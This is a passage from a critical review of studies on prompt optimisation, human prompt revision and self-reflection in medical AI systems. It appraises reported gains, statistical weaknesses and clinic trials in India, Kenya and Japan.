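Singhvi and colleagues report a median relative improvement of 53% with the best optimiser for each model and task, and gains of up to 3,400%. The largest gain was MedGemma's, a model trained on medical data, whose skin-tone score rose from 1.9 to 65.7. But the task has only three answer choices, so random guessing would score about 33. Five of the ten models scored below 17 with the original prompt, and one scored zero. The answer format is a likely cause of these low scores, as with the low GPQA scores in CorrectBench. The choices were the codes "12", "34" and "56", and one of GEPA's prompts includes an explanation that "12" stands for skin types I and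 II.

Some results varied enormously between searches. When a fourth optimiser searched for good examples to put in MedGemma's prompt, the average skin-tone score was 27.6, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 72.4 points. Intervals based on three searches are always wide, but SIMBA's whole interval was above the original prompt's score in all 20 comparisons on the two skin tasks. On the other three tasks, this happened in only 10 of 30 comparisons. The original prompt ran only once per model and task, so these comparisons don't account for chance variation in its score.

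The paper reports that optimisation helped in 45 of 50 combinations of model and task. This count uses whichever of four optimisers scored best on the test set, which makes an improvement by chance more likely. SIMBA, one of the four, beat the original prompt in 40 combinations.

In the other five combinations, the original prompt beat every optimiser, and three of these involved MedGemma. The paper's text mentions only one such case and names a different model, but its results table shows all five. On chest X-rays, MedGemma scored 37.5 with the original prompt, the best result of any model on that task. The four optimisers lowered its average to between 25.7 and 32.7. A hospital with a specialised model and a prompt that already suits it may therefore get worse results if it optimises the prompt.

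### When people revise the prompts

People can also learn from a prompt's failures without an optimiser. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts summaries for babies leaving a neonatal intensive care unit in India. GPT-4o mini writes each section from the baby's records. The team revised the prompts over 15 rounds, using lists of information that the drafts had omitted, and stopped when further rounds brought little improvement.

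People apparently revised the prompts, since the paper mentions clinician-directed changes and clinician-guided review and doesn't describe an automatic optimiser. It doesn't identify who made the revisions, and elsewhere it limits the clinicians' role to designing and validating the marking scheme. Another hospital would need to know whether revising the prompts requires a neonatologist's time or an engineer's.

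Between the first round and the last, omissions fell from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient (p = 0.028). Unsupported statements fell from 0.095 to 0.072 per patient, contradictions stayed at 0.095, and five quality scores rose by 0.006 to 0.022. None of the other changes was statistically significant. If the eight measures were independent and the revisions had no effect, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one p-value this low. However, the revisions specifically targeted omissions, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

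The improvement may not extend to other patients. Singh and colleagues compared the two rounds on a fixed group of patients and don't report keeping that group separate from the cases that guided the revisions. The system averaged 2.52 omissions across all 401 patients in the study, about as many as the first prompts produced in the fixed group. The fixed group may have had simpler records, or the revisions may have tailored the prompts to it.

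GPT-4o mini also scored the summaries, so it could have overlooked the same details twice. It counted an average of 6.74 omissions per patient in the doctors' own summaries, but more than a third of these were vital signs, such as blood pressure, some of which a doctor might reasonably leave out.

No prompt could recover information that the program had removed before the model read it. For most sections, the program kept only the last 8,000 characters of the source text, but the records of test results averaged about 220,000. Test results accounted for 332 of the system's 1,010 omissions. Another 409 involved medications, whose records the program didn't shorten, so missing source text explains only some of the omissions.

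Dividing the task into sections may have reduced omissions more than revising the wording did. In a separate comparison, replacing one general prompt for the whole summary with a prompt for each section reduced omissions from 5.12 to 3.00 per patient. That is about three times the reduction from 15 rounds of revision, though the patients may not have been the same.

HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems that look for signs of cognitive problems in clinical notes. Experts refined the prompts for one system, and five cooperating agents refined them for the other. Both systems did worse on an independent set of notes, in which such problems were as common as in practice, than on the balanced set used to refine the prompts.

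A drop like this can occur even if the model recognises each kind of note as well as before. Suppose a system catches 90% of patients with a problem and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the patients have the problem, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in ten does, that falls to 50%. For the same reason, MEDEC's accuracy figures would not carry over to a ward.

### What a systematic review found about self-reflection

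Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies, published between January 2019 and April 2025, of ways to reduce false statements by medical AI. Ten covered self-reflection or verification. The typical design was a loop like Self-Refine. One method had the model write down background knowledge and check it, then checked that its answer was consistent with it. Another was Chain-of-Verification, which Tie and colleagues also tested.

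The category also includes methods other than revision loops, such as Chain-of-Medical-Thought, which guides the model through the steps of a clinical diagnosis as it writes. That method reduced the most serious errors in medical reports by 38%, but this isn't evidence that a model can correct a finished draft.

Basu and Huynh report gains of 20% to 35% for self-reflection. They describe this as a reduction in false statements in their table, but as an improvement in factual accuracy in their text. The two measures can differ greatly. If 20% of answers contain a false statement, reducing that share by a quarter raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, a relative improvement of only about 6%.

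The studies used such different measures that the reviewers didn't combine their results statistically. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Seven of the studies were themselves reviews. Many tests took place in controlled settings instead of clinics. The review doesn't report regression rates, so its range of gains can't show whether a hospital should add a review step to a system that is already fairly accurate.

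### Studies in working clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the prospective studies, a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. About half of the officers had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit, marked concerns in green, yellow or red, and offered advice.

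Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is compatible with no effect. Experts rated the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when officers had the tool. Better documents therefore didn't clearly improve patients' health, and the EEG and neonatal studies measured only documents.

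The trial only compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't show what a different prompt or an added self-review step would contribute. An earlier audit, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 visits in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians found harmful advice from the model in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. The AI gave the feedback and a person made the revisions, but the balance between corrections and new errors matters here as it does in self-reflection.

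Doctors' questions can also lead a model to correct itself. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of the medical AI system AMIE, in which cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses. When they asked about a false statement, AMIE corrected it. But the cardiologists had already found the error, and the result doesn't show whether AMIE would also abandon a true statement if a doctor questioned it.

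*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial in Kyoto, using simulated patient records, in which doctors either edited a model's drafts of discharge summaries or wrote their own. Editing saved an average of 59 seconds per summary, but the interval ranged from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

None of these studies isolates how an AI's own revision or a rewritten prompt affects patient care, and no other prospective study appears to. Measuring that effect through treatment failures would be difficult, because detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% with 80% power would take almost 150,000 patients, even before allowing for patients who share a clinician. Harmful advice is more common and so easier to study. If the original prompt produced it in 7.8% of visits, as in the Kenyan audit, a trial with about 1,100 visits could detect a new prompt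 that halved the rate. Clinicians would have to review the advice without knowing which prompt had produced it.
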